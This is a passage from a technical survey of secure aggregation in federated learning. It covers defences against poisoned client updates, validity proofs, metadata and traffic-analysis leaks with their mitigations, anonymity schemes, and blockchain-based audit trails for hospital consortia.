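The limit also becomes less effective as the share of attackers grows. In the digit task, backdoors for common inputs almost never worked when attackers made up 6.6% of the cohort or less, but they worked more than half the time when attackers made up 26.7%.

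Choosing the limit is difficult too. A loose limit still lets attackers multiply their updates, while one that is too tight slows training by forcing honest clients to shrink theirs. Honest updates also get smaller as training progresses, so a fixed limit becomes looser. RoFL can have clients report the length of their updates and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. Clients don't have to prove these reports, because the median withstands false reports from just under half of them. However, the server learns the length of each client's update, which Lycklama and colleagues regard as a marginal loss of privacy.

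### What the proofs cost

For an update with 262,000 entries, a RoFL client on a fast machine needs 154 seconds to prove that every entry is within a limit, and about three times as long on a weaker one. It uploads 51 MB, 48 times the size of the plain update. Proving that the update's overall length is within a limit takes about the same time but requires uploading 75 MB. The server spends about 20 seconds checking each client's proof.

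Spot checks reduce the client's time to 9 seconds. The server picks random entries after the client has committed to all of them, and the client proves only that those entries are within the limit. If at least 0.5% of the entries break the limit, checking about 3,700 entries misses the violation less than once in 100 million attempts. But an attacker who changes a single entry, like the one in the ten-client example, would escape detection about 99% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues think a useful attack on so few entries would have to be extremely sophisticated. But in discussing another protocol that uses spot checks, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) point out in *ACORN* that large changes to one or a few entries can corrupt a model.

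*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has the clients check one another. Each client splits its update into Shamir shares and gives one to every other client, together with shares of a proof. Clients can easily add shares but can't easily multiply them, which makes it hard to compute an update's length because that requires squaring.

The solution, which EIFFeL takes from an earlier system called Prio, uses polynomials. Suppose a client's update is (3, 4). The client finds the line $f(x) = x + 2$, which passes through 3 at $x = 1$ and 4 at $x = 2$. It also shares the polynomial $h(x) = x^2 + 4x + 4$, which is $f(x)^2$. The other clients can obtain shares of the squares, 9 and 16, from $h$ without multiplying anything. They test $h$ at one random point. At $x = 7$, for instance, $f$ is 9, so $h$ should be 81. A client that understated its squares would have to share a different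 polynomial, which could match the true one at no more than two points. The real system works with numbers up to 56 bits long, so a false polynomial would almost certainly fail the test. The other clients work on shares throughout and learn only whether the test succeeded.

EIFFeL can apply any rule that consists of additions and multiplications with public settings. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested four such rules, including one that compares each update with an update computed from public data. If fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious, the server can correct for false answers from checkers, remove the bad updates and finish the round. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, each client computes for 1.3 seconds for updates with 1,000 entries. With 10,000 entries, each client computes for 11 seconds and transfers 132 MB. The total grows with the square of the number of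 clients.

ACORN greatly reduces the traffic by having each client commit to its whole update with a single 256-bit number, whereas a RoFL client sends a separate commitment for every entry. The client proves that no entry is too large by using random combinations of the entries. For example, it could give each entry a random plus or minus sign and add them all up. If one entry is enormous, the total will be enormous at least half the time, because it can't be small for both signs of that entry. A client that proves many such totals are small has therefore shown that all its entries are roughly within the limit. ACORN adds further steps to make the limit exact. A client needs less than 80 seconds for 250,000 entries.

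ACORN comes in two versions. ACORN-detect stops the round when it finds a violation, so a malicious client could prevent training by cheating every time. ACORN-robust removes the offender and continues. Clients that share a mask both commit to it, and a mismatch tells the server that one of them is cheating. Bell and colleagues compared how much data each client transfers when 5% of clients are malicious:

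| Protocol | 100 clients, 10,000 entries | 1,000 clients, 262,144 entries | Effect of an invalid update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31 KB | 705 KB | Enters the sum |
| SecAgg+ | 45 KB | 1,030 KB | Enters the sum unseen |
| RoFL | Over 2 MB | Over 51 MB | Can make the round fail |
| EIFFeL | 94 MB | 240 GB | Server removes it |
| ACORN-detect | 47 KB | 1,032 KB | Makes the round fail |
| ACORN-robust | 365 KB | 1,350 KB | Server removes it |

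The smaller RoFL figure and the larger EIFFeL figure are extrapolations. ACORN-robust's traffic rises to 14 MB in the larger setting if a third of the clients are malicious. The protocol also needs more than ten rounds of messages with 1,000 clients, and the server has to wait for slow phones in each round.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to three rounds. Clients encrypt their updates, and a committee of clients helps the server recover the sum of the keys, much as in Willow. The clients' calculations are mostly additions and multiplications by public numbers, so the proofs take little computation. Armadillo computes a sum up to seven times as fast as ACORN-robust. It requires that malicious clients and dropouts together make up less than a third of the cohort and less than a third of the committee.

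Armadillo protects updates only from an honest-but-curious server. Ma and colleagues also argue that RoFL's and ACORN's claims of privacy against a dishonest server fail under rigorous analysis once clients have to prove that their inputs are within limits. The usual security argument depends on choosing a hash function's outputs after the fact, which the validity proofs prevent. This is a gap in the mathematical argument rather than a working attack, but it means that these protocols may not give a consortium both input checks and protection from a dishonest server.

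### Splitting updates between two servers

Checking becomes easier with two servers that don't collude. In Prio, which Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh designed in 2017, a client with the number 12 might split it into two shares, sending 45 to one server and 67 to the other. These add up to 12 modulo 100, but each looks random alone. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and the two totals together give the sum over all clients. The client also sends shares of a polynomial proof of the kind described above, and the servers check it together. One honest server is enough to keep the updates private, but both must follow the protocol for the result to be correct.

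The internet specification *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* describes Prio3, a descendant of this method, and the general interface that such schemes should follow. A companion draft, PINE, covers the case that matters most for federated learning, which is limiting the magnitude (Euclidean norm) of a long vector.

ELSA, a 2023 protocol, also uses two servers and checks the size of updates. It is designed to keep updates private even if one server breaks the rules and colludes with some of the clients. *FLiPD* (Chandran, Önen and Schneider, 2026) reports that a client submitting an update with 100,000 parameters sends 51.6 MB in ELSA and 59.1 MB in Prio, compared with 0.4 MB for an unprotected update.

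The hardest requirement to meet may be having servers that are run independently of each other. Lycklama and colleagues report from discussions with companies that organisations have struggled to set this up, even with an outside non-profit running one of the servers. A hospital consortium may find it easier than a phone company, because two of its members, or a member and a regulator, could run the servers. But the hospitals would need to trust those two never to pool the data their servers receive.

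### Comparing updates that nobody can read

A size limit applies to each update separately, but outlier detection requires comparing updates, which some protocols do on secret shares. BREA, an early example, runs a version of Krum in which the clients use their shares to compute the distance between every pair of updates, and the server uses these distances to discard outliers. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out that BREA reveals all the distances.

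Distances between inputs can help a server recover the inputs themselves. In the three-client example, the inputs were 12, 30 and 7, so the distances between them are 18, 5 and 23. A server that knows these distances and the total of 49 can work out all three inputs. The second and third are farthest apart, so the first lies between them, 5 from the third and 18 from the second. If the third input, $c$, is the smallest, the inputs are $c$, $c + 5$ and $c + 23$, which add up to 49 only when $c$ is 7. The third can't be the largest, because $c$ would then not be a whole number, as the inputs are.

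Real updates are safer because they have many entries, so the distances between them determine the shape they form but not its orientation. The distances still show which hospitals have similar patients. A server that colludes with a client can also test a guess about another client's update by having its accomplice submit the guess, which is confirmed if the distance between the two is zero.

Later protocols reduce the overhead of this approach. ByzSecAgg splits updates into smaller pieces before computing the distances between the updates. RFLPA compares the direction of each update with that of a trusted reference update, as FLTrust does. ByzSFL has each client calculate the weight its own update should get and prove that the calculation is correct. A single similarity score reveals less than a full table of distances, but anyone who sees it learns how closely a client's data resembles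 the reference.

FLiPD keeps both distances and scores hidden. Each client sends a short random seed to one server and its update, masked with the expanded seed, to the other. For each client, the servers then add up the number of bits in which its update differs from each of the others. They keep only updates whose total is within two standard deviations of the mean. The servers do all of this on shares, so they never learn which updates they have dropped, or even how many. A client sends almost exactly as much data as it would without protection. The servers do most of the extra work, exchanging 7 GB per training round with 100 clients and 100,000 parameters.

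The filter itself performed poorly. Chandran and colleagues tested four attacks on two datasets with 20% of the clients malicious. FLiPD was more accurate than plain averaging in only two of the eight tests. On handwritten digits with false labels, its accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 77.2% for plain averaging and 83.6% for FLAME. Even without an attack, FLiPD was somewhat less accurate than plain averaging, which may explain part of the difference.

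The two-standard-deviation rule probably contributed as well. Suppose eight honest clients each have a total distance of 10 and two attackers each have 100. The mean is 28 and the standard deviation is 36, so the rule accepts anything up to 100, including both attackers. Because outliers raise the standard deviation, the members of a group that makes up a fifth or more of the clients can never all lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. The rule can catch a lone attacker among ten hospitals, but two attackers can escape it by sending equally unusual updates.

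Majority voting needs no threshold. In *TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026), each device reports only whether each weight should go up or down, coded as 1 or −1. An attacker gets one vote per weight like everyone else and gains nothing by exaggerating. Ordinary secure aggregation could add up the votes, but the total can reveal how individual devices voted. If ten devices produce a total of 10, every one of them voted for an increase.

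Joo and colleagues therefore compute only the winner. With three voters, the total $x$ can be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and the polynomial

$$
F(x) = \frac{13x - x^3}{12}
$$

gives 1 for either positive total and −1 for either negative one. The devices can evaluate such a polynomial on shares of the total, so a local server learns which side won but not by how much. In their design, many local servers report to a central cloud, and a further layer of masks hides each local result from it. A dishonest local server can still report the wrong winner for its devices. The protocol limits how much this can change the final vote but doesn't always detect it.

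### Sums over small groups

The server can also divide the clients into groups, run secure aggregation within each one, and compare the group averages. In the example, if the attacker's group has ten members, its average is 8 while every other group's average is 5. If the server takes the median of the group averages, it gets 5, so the 8 doesn't affect the result.

With 100 clients in ten groups, four attackers can spoil at most four groups, so the median of the group results still falls within the range of the honest ones. Five attackers can spoil half the groups, and if clients are grouped at random, this happens about a third of the time. Ten attackers spoil 6.7 groups on average. A median over individual updates could withstand 49 attackers, so grouping removes most of the median's protection.

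Smaller groups withstand more attackers but hide each client among fewer others:

| Group size | Number of groups | Attackers that can never spoil half the groups | Clients in each visible sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 24 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 100 |

Splitting a cohort of 100 clients into groups of ten leaves each client much less protected. The limit on what one sum can reveal about a client becomes more than ten times as high, according to Elkordy and colleagues' formula. If the clients use differential privacy, the members of each group must add enough noise to protect their own sum. Each client then adds about 3.2 times as much noise as it would in the full cohort, and the total noise across all 100 clients rises by the same factor.

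Regrouping clients every round creates another risk because it gives the server new equations each time, as changing cohorts do. If the same 100 clients always took part with unchanged updates, and the server knew who was in each group, it could solve for every client's update after about 11 rounds. Fixed groups would avoid this problem, but attackers could then learn which groups they were in and coordinate.

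Zhang and colleagues try to resolve this in SAFELearning by hiding the random groups from both the clients and the server. Attackers don't know who is in which group, so they can't spread themselves evenly across the groups or adjust their updates to one another. The server sees only the leading digits of each group's result, but it can still notice when one group has moved a weight by 3 while the others have hardly moved it, and it then discards that group. In tests with few attackers, this reduced the success of backdoors to zero in most cases.

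The method assumes that attackers have to enlarge their updates, so a patient attacker who targets rare inputs might go unnoticed. It also penalises honest clients that share a group with an attacker. If four attackers are in four different groups of ten clients, the server discards 36 honest updates along with the four malicious ones.

*CQSA* (Nath and Kasyap, 2026) proposes even smaller groups, of four or five clients, for a form of secure aggregation that runs on quantum hardware, where larger groups are too error-prone. The server can apply a median, Krum or other rules to the group results. The grouping would work equally well with ordinary masks, but each client would have only three or four others to hide among, and fewer if some colluded with the server.

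Grouping suits large cohorts of phones better than consortia. Ten hospitals could form five pairs, which would withstand two attackers, but a hospital that saw its pair's result could work out its partner's update. Validity proofs are a better choice for such a small group because they keep all ten updates in one sum, and a hospital can take a few minutes to compute a proof.

### True data and unusual data

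No check on an update can show that the data behind it is true. Ma and colleagues say Armadillo guarantees that malicious clients can do no more than misreport their inputs within the permitted range. If a hospital labels malignant tumours as benign and trains on them with unmodified software, its update may have an ordinary size and direction. A more ambitious proof could show that the hospital computed its update correctly from a particular set of records, but not that the labels in those records are correct.

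Stricter rules have the opposite problem of excluding honest clients. Suppose nine hospitals treat mostly adults and the tenth treats children. For a weight that matters only to children, the nine send updates of 0 and the tenth sends 0.8. The median is 0, so the children's hospital has no effect on that weight, however many rounds it joins. Plain averaging would move the weight by 0.08 per round. With a size limit of 0.5, the hospital would have to cut its update to 0.5, but the average would still move the weight by 0.05. A size limit is therefore fairer to unusual clients than a median or a filter, but for the same reason it is weaker against an attacker who targets rare cases.

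Lycklama and colleagues argue that this conflict is inherent in learning. A model must be able to memorise rare examples to handle them well, and backdoors for rare inputs use the same ability. A server that sees a single unfamiliar update cannot reliably tell whether it reflects a rare disease or a planted error. Rejecting both kinds of update protects most patients but disadvantages those whose conditions are already underrepresented in the data.

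Hidden checks can also make unfair exclusion hard to discover. FLiPD drops outliers without telling anyone, so a children's hospital could take part for months without learning that its updates never counted. EIFFeL publishes the list of rejected clients, and a client that the server wrongly rejected can publish evidence that its update passed the test. But this procedure checks only whether the server applied the rule correctly. If the rule rejects updates from hospitals with unusual patients, the children's hospital has to persuade the consortium to change it, and may have to reveal something about its patients in the process.

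## What participation itself discloses

Secure aggregation hides almost none of the metadata about participation, such as who took part, when, how often and with how much data. SecAgg creates some of this metadata itself, since it needs lists of who joined and who dropped out. Theorists take this for granted. For example, the proofs in *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) treat the set of clients that dropped out as public knowledge.

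### What stays visible

The table assumes a protocol like SecAgg, in which every message passes through the server over TLS. The network observer might be an internet provider or someone within range of a client's wi-fi.

| Fact | Server | Other clients | Network observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joined | Yes | Yes, from the list of keys | Partly, from network addresses |
| When and how often | Yes | Only for rounds they join themselves | Yes, from connection times |
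| Who dropped out | Yes | Yes, from the list of survivors | Sometimes, if a connection stops early |
| How long a client trained | Yes | No | Yes, from the gap between download and upload |
| Message sizes | Yes | No | Yes, approximately |
| Network address | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of records, if the client sends it unmasked as a weight | Yes | Only if the server passes it on | No |

Since phones usually train while idle and charging, a log of when a phone took part roughly shows when its owner sleeps. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026), a survey covering household and industrial devices, lists activity patterns and when a building is occupied among the things traffic can reveal. The risk is greater on low-power networks, where devices transmit so rarely that each message stands out.

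Taking part can also reveal something about a client's data. Daly and colleagues report that when Google trained its Japanese keyboard model on trusted hardware, most available phones that had uploaded nothing had no eligible data. An upload for that model therefore suggests that the phone's owner types in Japanese.

### Five hospitals and a rare disease

Suppose hospitals A to E train a model every week to recognise a rare muscle disease. They mask their updates but send their patient numbers in the clear, as weights: 40, 25, 60, 15 and 20. Someone who sees the server's log might draw these conclusions:

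| Record in the log | Possible inference | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| D joins the study | A competitor concludes that D is building a specialist clinic | D has a few old cases and an interested doctor |
| D's weight doubles from 15 to 30 | An insurer expects twice as many claims for an expensive drug | D has digitised its paper records |
| E misses three weeks in March | A journalist suspects a cyberattack | E was replacing its computers |

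All three inferences are illustrations, not experimental results, and each could easily be wrong. Even a wrong guess can hurt a hospital if an insurer or a newspaper acts on it. Small numbers can also expose individuals. If D's weight rises from 15 to 16 in the week a local teacher saw a neurologist there, a neighbour with access to the log might guess the diagnosis.

The competitor may already be a member of the consortium, but the insurer and the journalist would need a leaked log, a press release or a public ledger.

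When the clients are patients instead of hospitals, participation alone can reveal their condition. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi (*AnoFel*, 2023) point out that joining a study of a rare disease or of sexual abuse implies being ill or a victim. They add that participation could expose someone's location in a project on self-driving cars, or their finances in one on loans.

Attendance records also help with attacks on the updates themselves, such as the one by Kerkouche and colleagues that compares sums from different rounds.

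### Hiding the size of the data

In ordinary federated averaging, each client sends the server its record count along with its model. *Privacy-preserving Weighted Federated Learning within Oracle-Aided MPC Framework* (2020) argues that both need protection. Omitting the count would not fully hide it from a server that can read individual updates, because gradients computed from less data tend to be noisier. *Whispers of Data* (2025) uses this to estimate a client's dataset size, after comparing gradients from datasets of 200 to 2,000 examples. Masks prevent this kind of estimate by hiding individual updates from the server.

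A client can hide its record count by sending it through the same secure sum as its update. In the Flower software, as described in *Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning in Flower* (2022), each client multiplies its update by its record count, puts the count at the front of the resulting list, and masks the whole list. Suppose the five hospitals' updates for one model weight are 2, 4, 1, 8 and 3. Hospital D, with 15 patients and an update of 8, masks the pair (15, 120). The server learns only the sum of the five pairs, (160, 420), and divides 420 by 160 to get the weighted average, 2.625.

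Multiplying entries by weights makes them larger, so the modulus must be larger too. With five hospitals and 16-bit entries, each masked entry takes 19 bits without weights and 25 bits with weights of up to 100, which makes uploads about a third bigger. Flower's software caps the weight so that the total cannot wrap around. *Secure Weighted Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) describes a different design with similar overhead, which uses homomorphic encryption and includes a check against fraudulent messages. It reports 1.2 times the running time and 1.3 times the traffic of existing approaches.

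In a small consortium, the total can reveal one hospital's patient count. If E misses the next round and the total falls from 160 to 140, E has about 20 patients. The subtraction is nearly exact because patient counts, unlike model updates, barely change from week to week. The total reveals less when every hospital participates. If D's count doubles, the total rises by 15, but the server cannot tell which hospital grew.

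The hospitals could avoid this by setting the cap to 1, which gives them all equal weight. But Hospital C, with 60 patients, would then count no more than D, with 15, and the model would probably perform worse. Rounding the counts into broad bands, such as 1 to 25 and 26 to 50, is a compromise that hides most weekly changes and keeps most of the benefit of weighting.

Hiding record counts from the server is not enough if institutions can infer them from what the server sends back. *ULDP-FL* (2023) considers people who have records at several institutions, and weights each institution's contribution for a person according to how many of that person's records it holds. If a server computed these weights and sent them out, each institution could use them to estimate how many records the others hold. The paper concludes that the counts need protection from both the server and the other institutions.

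### What network observers have learned in tests

Encryption leaves packet sizes, directions and the intervals between packets visible, as *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) notes. In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper at a wi-fi access point could use this information to tell convolutional networks, used mostly for images, from recurrent networks, which suit sequences such as heart traces. Three computers trained various models, and the eavesdropper recorded about five minutes of encrypted traffic at a time.

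The attack's F1 scores, which fall with both misses and false alarms and have a maximum of 1, were at least 0.98 when the attacker had trained on every kind of model in the test, and between 0.88 and 0.91 when the test included unfamiliar models. The researchers argue that the type of model also hints at the type of data. This is plausible, but every recurrent network in their tests trained on sequences, so the results can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the data.

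The same approach works over mobile networks. A 5G base station encrypts users' data but not the scheduling messages that tell each device when to transmit and how much. In *FLINT*, Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) picked up these messages with a radio receiver. The network changes devices' temporary identifiers, but the researchers used timing alone to match all eight identifiers in a ten-minute recording to the three devices they belonged to. They then distinguished convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers (the type behind modern language models) with an average F1 score of 0.930.

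The attack was much worse at recognising traffic from outside the three families. When the researchers included unfamiliar models and traffic unrelated to federated learning, it wrongly assigned 89% of these samples to one of the three. An eavesdropper would therefore need to know already that a device was taking part. A better classifier might fix this, but the experiment does not show that an eavesdropper can pick participants out of ordinary mobile traffic.

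Learning the type of model would reveal little about the five hospitals, because a consortium that studies muscle scans has probably said so in a press release. Timing could reveal more. For illustration, if D usually takes ten minutes to train and starts taking twenty, the server or D's internet provider might guess that D's data has doubled, even though D masks its patient count, but a slower computer could cause the same delay.

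An attacker who knows when a client transmits can also disrupt training. FLINT jammed one client's uploads, and rounds that normally took 44 seconds took 243 on average because the server waited for every client. The final model was about as accurate as without the jamming.

### A 27-byte leak

The clearest demonstration concerns a single person's data. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) looked for side channels (unintended signals such as timing or memory use) in Google's trusted hardware system for statistics. In this system, several isolated machines each count part of the uploads and send encrypted subtotals to another machine, which adds noise for differential privacy before releasing the result.

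Suppose the query counts how many people use each app on each kind of phone. An insider at the company wants to know whether a particular person uses Reddit on Android or on an iPhone.

1. The insider submits fake uploads for five combinations: Reddit, Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube, all on Android.
2. The target's real upload arrives at the same machine.
3. If it is Reddit on Android, the machine raises an existing count. If it is Reddit on an iPhone, the machine has to add a new row.
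4. The machine encrypts its subtotals and sends them on. The message is 190 bytes long in the first case and 217 in the second.

The insider cannot decrypt the message but can see its length, and the noise is added too late to hide it. These figures come from a preliminary version of the software. The attack needs an insider who can flood one machine with fake uploads, but it identifies one person's entry with certainty, which differential privacy is supposed to rule out.

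The engineers' defence is to add a random amount of padding to each message:

$$
\text{padding} = \max(0,\ \tau + \eta), \qquad \tau = \Delta + \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{2\delta}.
$$

Here $\Delta$ is the most that one person's entry can change the length, and $\eta$ is random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $\Delta/\varepsilon$, which peaks at zero and falls away on both sides. Since padding cannot be negative, $\tau$ shifts the noise upwards so that it almost never has to be cut off at zero.

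With $\Delta = 27$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, $\tau$ is about 257 bytes. The two messages then average 447 and 474 bytes, but each varies randomly by several dozen bytes. An insider who initially thought the two phones equally likely could become at most 73% sure, ignoring $\delta$. In practice, $\Delta$ is larger because app names can be long. The software calculates it from the query. The padding does not grow with the message, so its size relative to the message halves each time the number of rows doubles.

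Memory use leaks information in a similar way. The table that holds the counts grows only when it reaches certain sizes. An insider can fill it with fake entries to just below one of these sizes and see whether the target's entry makes it grow. Growth causes a burst of page faults (requests for more memory), which a standard monitoring tool on the host machine can count. Bell-Clark and colleagues propose making the table grow at a random point before it is full. Google has added the padding to its open-source library, but not yet the random growth point. The paper lists four more side channels as open research: when machines send messages, where they read and write data, which parts of the program they run, and which parts of their encrypted memory change.

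Daly and colleagues suggest two ways to stop the operator of Google's training system from seeing which uploads each round uses. The uploads could be shuffled in a way that outsiders can verify, or the program could request more uploads than it needs and secretly choose among them. Either would also strengthen the provable privacy guarantee without extra noise, because an attacker would no longer know which rounds a person's data had influenced.

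### Padding, schedules and dummy updates

Unless clients compress them, masked updates already have a fixed length, because every client sends the same number of entries, each with the same number of bits. That length still reveals the size of the model. In the FLINT study, Shuvo and colleagues tested a defence in which clients padded every update to 5 MB or 10 MB. Traffic rose by between 14% and 89%, but only 20.2% of the samples went unidentified. Padding to 5 MB hid the convolutional networks completely, while padding to 10 MB left 85% of them identifiable. Neither size hid the recurrent networks, apparently because the rhythm of their training made them identifiable.

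Clients therefore need to hide their timing as well. Shuvo and colleagues warn in the FLARE study that padding and random schedules use up scarce bandwidth and slow training on small devices. Hospitals can hide their timing with less overhead, because the server has to wait for the slowest hospital anyway. If all five upload at two in the morning, regardless of when they finished training, nobody can tell how long each one took.

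A hospital can hide its absence by sending a dummy update. In the weighted scheme, hospital E masks and sends a list of zeros and a patient count of zero. This looks like any other masked update and leaves the average unchanged. The total count still falls from 160 to 140, but the server cannot tell which hospital was absent unless it already knows that E has 20 patients.

Dummies make the cohort look larger than it is, so the other hospitals' updates are hidden among fewer real ones than they think. If the clients each add a share of the noise for differential privacy, a dummy must include its share too. A hospital also has to be online to send a dummy, so dummies would hide a quiet month but not a cyberattack that shut its systems down. E could pay an outside company to send them, but that company would need E's signing key.

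### Relays that hide addresses

A client can hide its network address by sending messages through someone else. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020), a survey, lists proxies, VPNs, Tor and networks in which clients forward one another's updates. Proxies and VPNs require trust in a third party, and researchers have found ways to identify some Tor users. According to the survey, these services also probably could not support widespread use of federated learning.

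*UnlinkableDFL* (Feng, Grübl and colleagues, 2026) presents a relay network for training without a central server. Each participant cuts its update into packets of equal size, wraps them in layers of encryption and sends each one by a different route through other participants. A relay can remove only one layer, which reveals the next stop. Before sending packets on, the relay mixes them with dummy packets, shuffles them and gives each a random delay. With all these measures in place, an eavesdropper did no better than chance at identifying a packet's sender.

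Most of the overhead comes from the delays and the forwarding. Relays also don't protect against the recipient, who decrypts the packets and may recognise a participant from patterns in its update. Masks would hide those patterns, but with pairwise masks the clients have to know whose keys to use, so they again need a list of participants.

### Anonymity and fake clients

The list of participants exists partly to keep out fake clients, which a dishonest server could use to isolate a real one. But the list also identifies who took part, which is a problem for a patient who wants to stay anonymous.

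AnoFel tries to resolve this by having clients prove they are genuine without giving their names. It works with an encryption scheme and a committee that decrypts only the total, so clients don't need one another's keys.

1. A trusted source, such as a hospital, signs a patient's dataset together with the patient's public key.
2. The patient's device publishes a commitment to both on a public bulletin board. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that one of the approved sources signed them, without revealing which.
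3. In each round, the device trains on the data, adds noise, encrypts its update and proves that it belongs to one of the registered clients, again without revealing which.
4. It also sends encrypted zeros to the committees of other training projects. Someone who sees the device submit an update can't tell whether it was for a project on HIV or on hay fever.

With 512 clients and a mid-sized image model, a round took 17.5 seconds, 2.8 times as long as with SecAgg and 1.3 times as long as with another scheme that needs less interaction. Each decoy adds to this time because it must look like a real encrypted update. At least two honest clients must also take part in every round.

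Anonymity also moves trust to the hospitals that sign the data. A hospital that colluded with the server could sign datasets for patients who don't exist, and the proofs would hide which hospital was responsible. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi also assume that clients behave honestly after registering. If a client poisoned the model, nobody could tell which client had done it.

Five hospitals under contract can't be anonymous to one another and have little reason to try. They can keep the membership list and still hide what each member does from week to week by using dummy updates and a fixed schedule.

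A client may want to prove that it took part in training, for example to claim a share of the profits or to demand that a company remove its data from a model. In *FedPoP*, İşler, van Kempen and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier proposals that record participants on a public ledger, because anyone can then compile a client's history. In their design, the clients in a round jointly create a signature and a secret. A client can later show the company running the model that it holds both, without revealing its name or letting the company link two of its proofs. The design adds 0.97 seconds to each round, and a proof takes 0.06 seconds. The server that coordinated the training still knows which clients took part.

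## What a blockchain audit trail adds

A ledger is an append-only record that several parties keep together, and a blockchain is the best-known kind. Its members group entries into blocks, and each block contains a hash of the one before it, so anyone with a copy can detect a change to an old entry. The members use a consensus procedure to agree on which block comes next. Many blockchains also run smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger. Anyone can read a public blockchain such as Ethereum. On a permissioned one, an authority or the members decide who may read and write.

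### Why consortia want a ledger

Competing companies or hospitals may not agree on who should run the server. In *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning*, Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues (2021) object that ordinary federated learning concentrates power in a central custodian and stops working if that custodian fails. *Secure Data Sharing in Federated Learning through Blockchain-Based Aggregation* (2024) notes that in EIFFeL, where clients check one another's hidden updates, the server can still alter the final sum undetected. The paper therefore proposes giving the server's job to a blockchain, but leaves building that part to future work.

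A traceable record also lets a consortium credit and pay each member for data, image labelling or algorithms, according to *Swarm learning network for privacy-preserving and collaborative deep learning assisted diagnosis*, a study of fracture diagnosis. The same record can support penalties. Castillo, Rieger and colleagues (2023) argue in *FLEDGE* that without penalties, a malicious client can keep trying to poison the model until it succeeds.

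### One round in FLEDGE

FLEDGE uses homomorphic encryption instead of masks. One smart contract, the Gateway, computes on encrypted models, and another, the Defender, holds the decryption key. Clients have to trust that nobody controls both contracts. Training leaves the following entries on the ledger.

1. The owner of the task posts the public encryption key, the number of rounds and the total reward.
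2. Each client adds a random offset to its model, encrypts the result and submits it. The encrypted model goes to a database outside the ledger. The ledger records the client's ID (such as the wallet address for payments), a model ID and the encrypted offset.
3. The two contracts compute a score for each model, the cosine distance, which measures how far its direction differs from that of the current shared model. The ledger records the score in the clear.
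4. The Defender sorts the scores into groups. It treats the group closest to the shared model as benign and the rest as malicious, and the ledger lists the IDs on each side.
5. The ledger records the reward for each benign client. Malicious clients get nothing.
6. The contracts average the benign models, and the ledger stores the new shared model both encrypted and in the clear.

With a total reward $R$, an aggregator's fee $R_C$, $T$ rounds and $b$ benign clients, each benign client earns

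$$
\frac{R - R_C}{T\,b}
$$

per round. Suppose $R$ is 1,000 tokens, $R_C$ is 100 and training takes 10 rounds. Ten benign clients earn 9 tokens each. If the Defender rejects one of them, the other nine earn 10.

The Gateway loses part of its fee if it tries to decrypt a single client's model. A first attempt after ten training sessions would cost it about 10% of the maximum fee, by the paper's formula. This is a mild deterrent, but the Defender also refuses the request. Castillo and colleagues simulated the blockchain on one computer, with a single organisation running every node, so they did not test how the system works among parties that distrust one another.

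### A public chain with trusted hardware

*Robust Blockchain-Based Federated Learning* (Akram, Gritti and colleagues, 2025) uses Secret Network, a public blockchain whose smart contracts run inside Intel's trusted hardware. The contract's owner authorises the clients. Each client encrypts its update and pays a fee to submit it as a transaction. The client also cites the earlier transaction that produced the model it started from, so the contract can reject updates based on an old model.

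The contract decrypts the updates inside the trusted hardware and holds them until it has at least half as many updates as there are authorised clients. It then combines them with Krum, a trimmed mean or a median. Anyone on the network can request the latest model and the list of authorised clients, unless the owner switches this off.

| Information | FLEDGE | Akram and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
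| Who may take part or did | In the clear | In the clear |
| Client's update | Encrypted, outside the ledger | Encrypted, in a transaction |
| Score used to filter updates | In the clear | Computed inside trusted hardware |
| Money | Reward, in the clear | Fee for each submission |
| Starting model | Known from the round | Hash of an earlier transaction |
| New shared model | In the clear | Available to anyone who asks |

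In a test with ten clients and records from 2,126 patients, a client needed about four seconds to submit an update. The fee rises with each update the contract already holds, so the tenth client in a round pays ten times as much as the first. This is a problem for larger models because the network rejects transactions whose fees are too high.

### From one server's log to everyone's copy

These ledgers mostly record facts that a server would have seen anyway, as the five-hospital example showed, but more parties can see them, and for longer. *Substra* (Galtier and Marini, 2019) describes a ledger for medical and pharmaceutical consortia in which every member holds an identical copy of all past, present and scheduled operations. A hospital that joined such a consortium in its third year could read who had trained what in the first week. Erasing that record would require every member to delete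 its copy, whereas a server's operator can delete an old log alone.

The order of entries reveals more than each entry alone. In Akram and colleagues' design, the time between the cited transaction and the new submission sets an upper limit on how long the client trained. In FLEDGE, any reader can subtract one round's shared model from the next to get the average update, and the list of benign clients shows exactly whose updates it contains. An attacker needs both to compare sums from different rounds. Secure aggregation normally gives the sums to the server and the clients, but FLEDGE's ledger keeps them available to every reader, including anyone who learns of a better attack years later.

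A ledger can also expose dummy updates. A hospital using FLEDGE might try to hide a quiet month by resubmitting the current model unchanged. The published score would reveal that the update was a dummy, because its distance from the current model would be almost exactly zero.

### Scores and payments describe the data

Suppose the five hospitals share 1,600 tokens a week in proportion to their patient numbers, which are 40, 25, 60, 15 and 20. The ledger records payments of 400, 250, 600, 150 and 200. If hospital A mentions its 40 patients in a journal article, any reader can use the ledger to work out that hospitals earn 10 tokens per patient, and therefore that hospital D has 15 patients. Patient numbers can be worked out from the payments even if the hospitals masked them during training.

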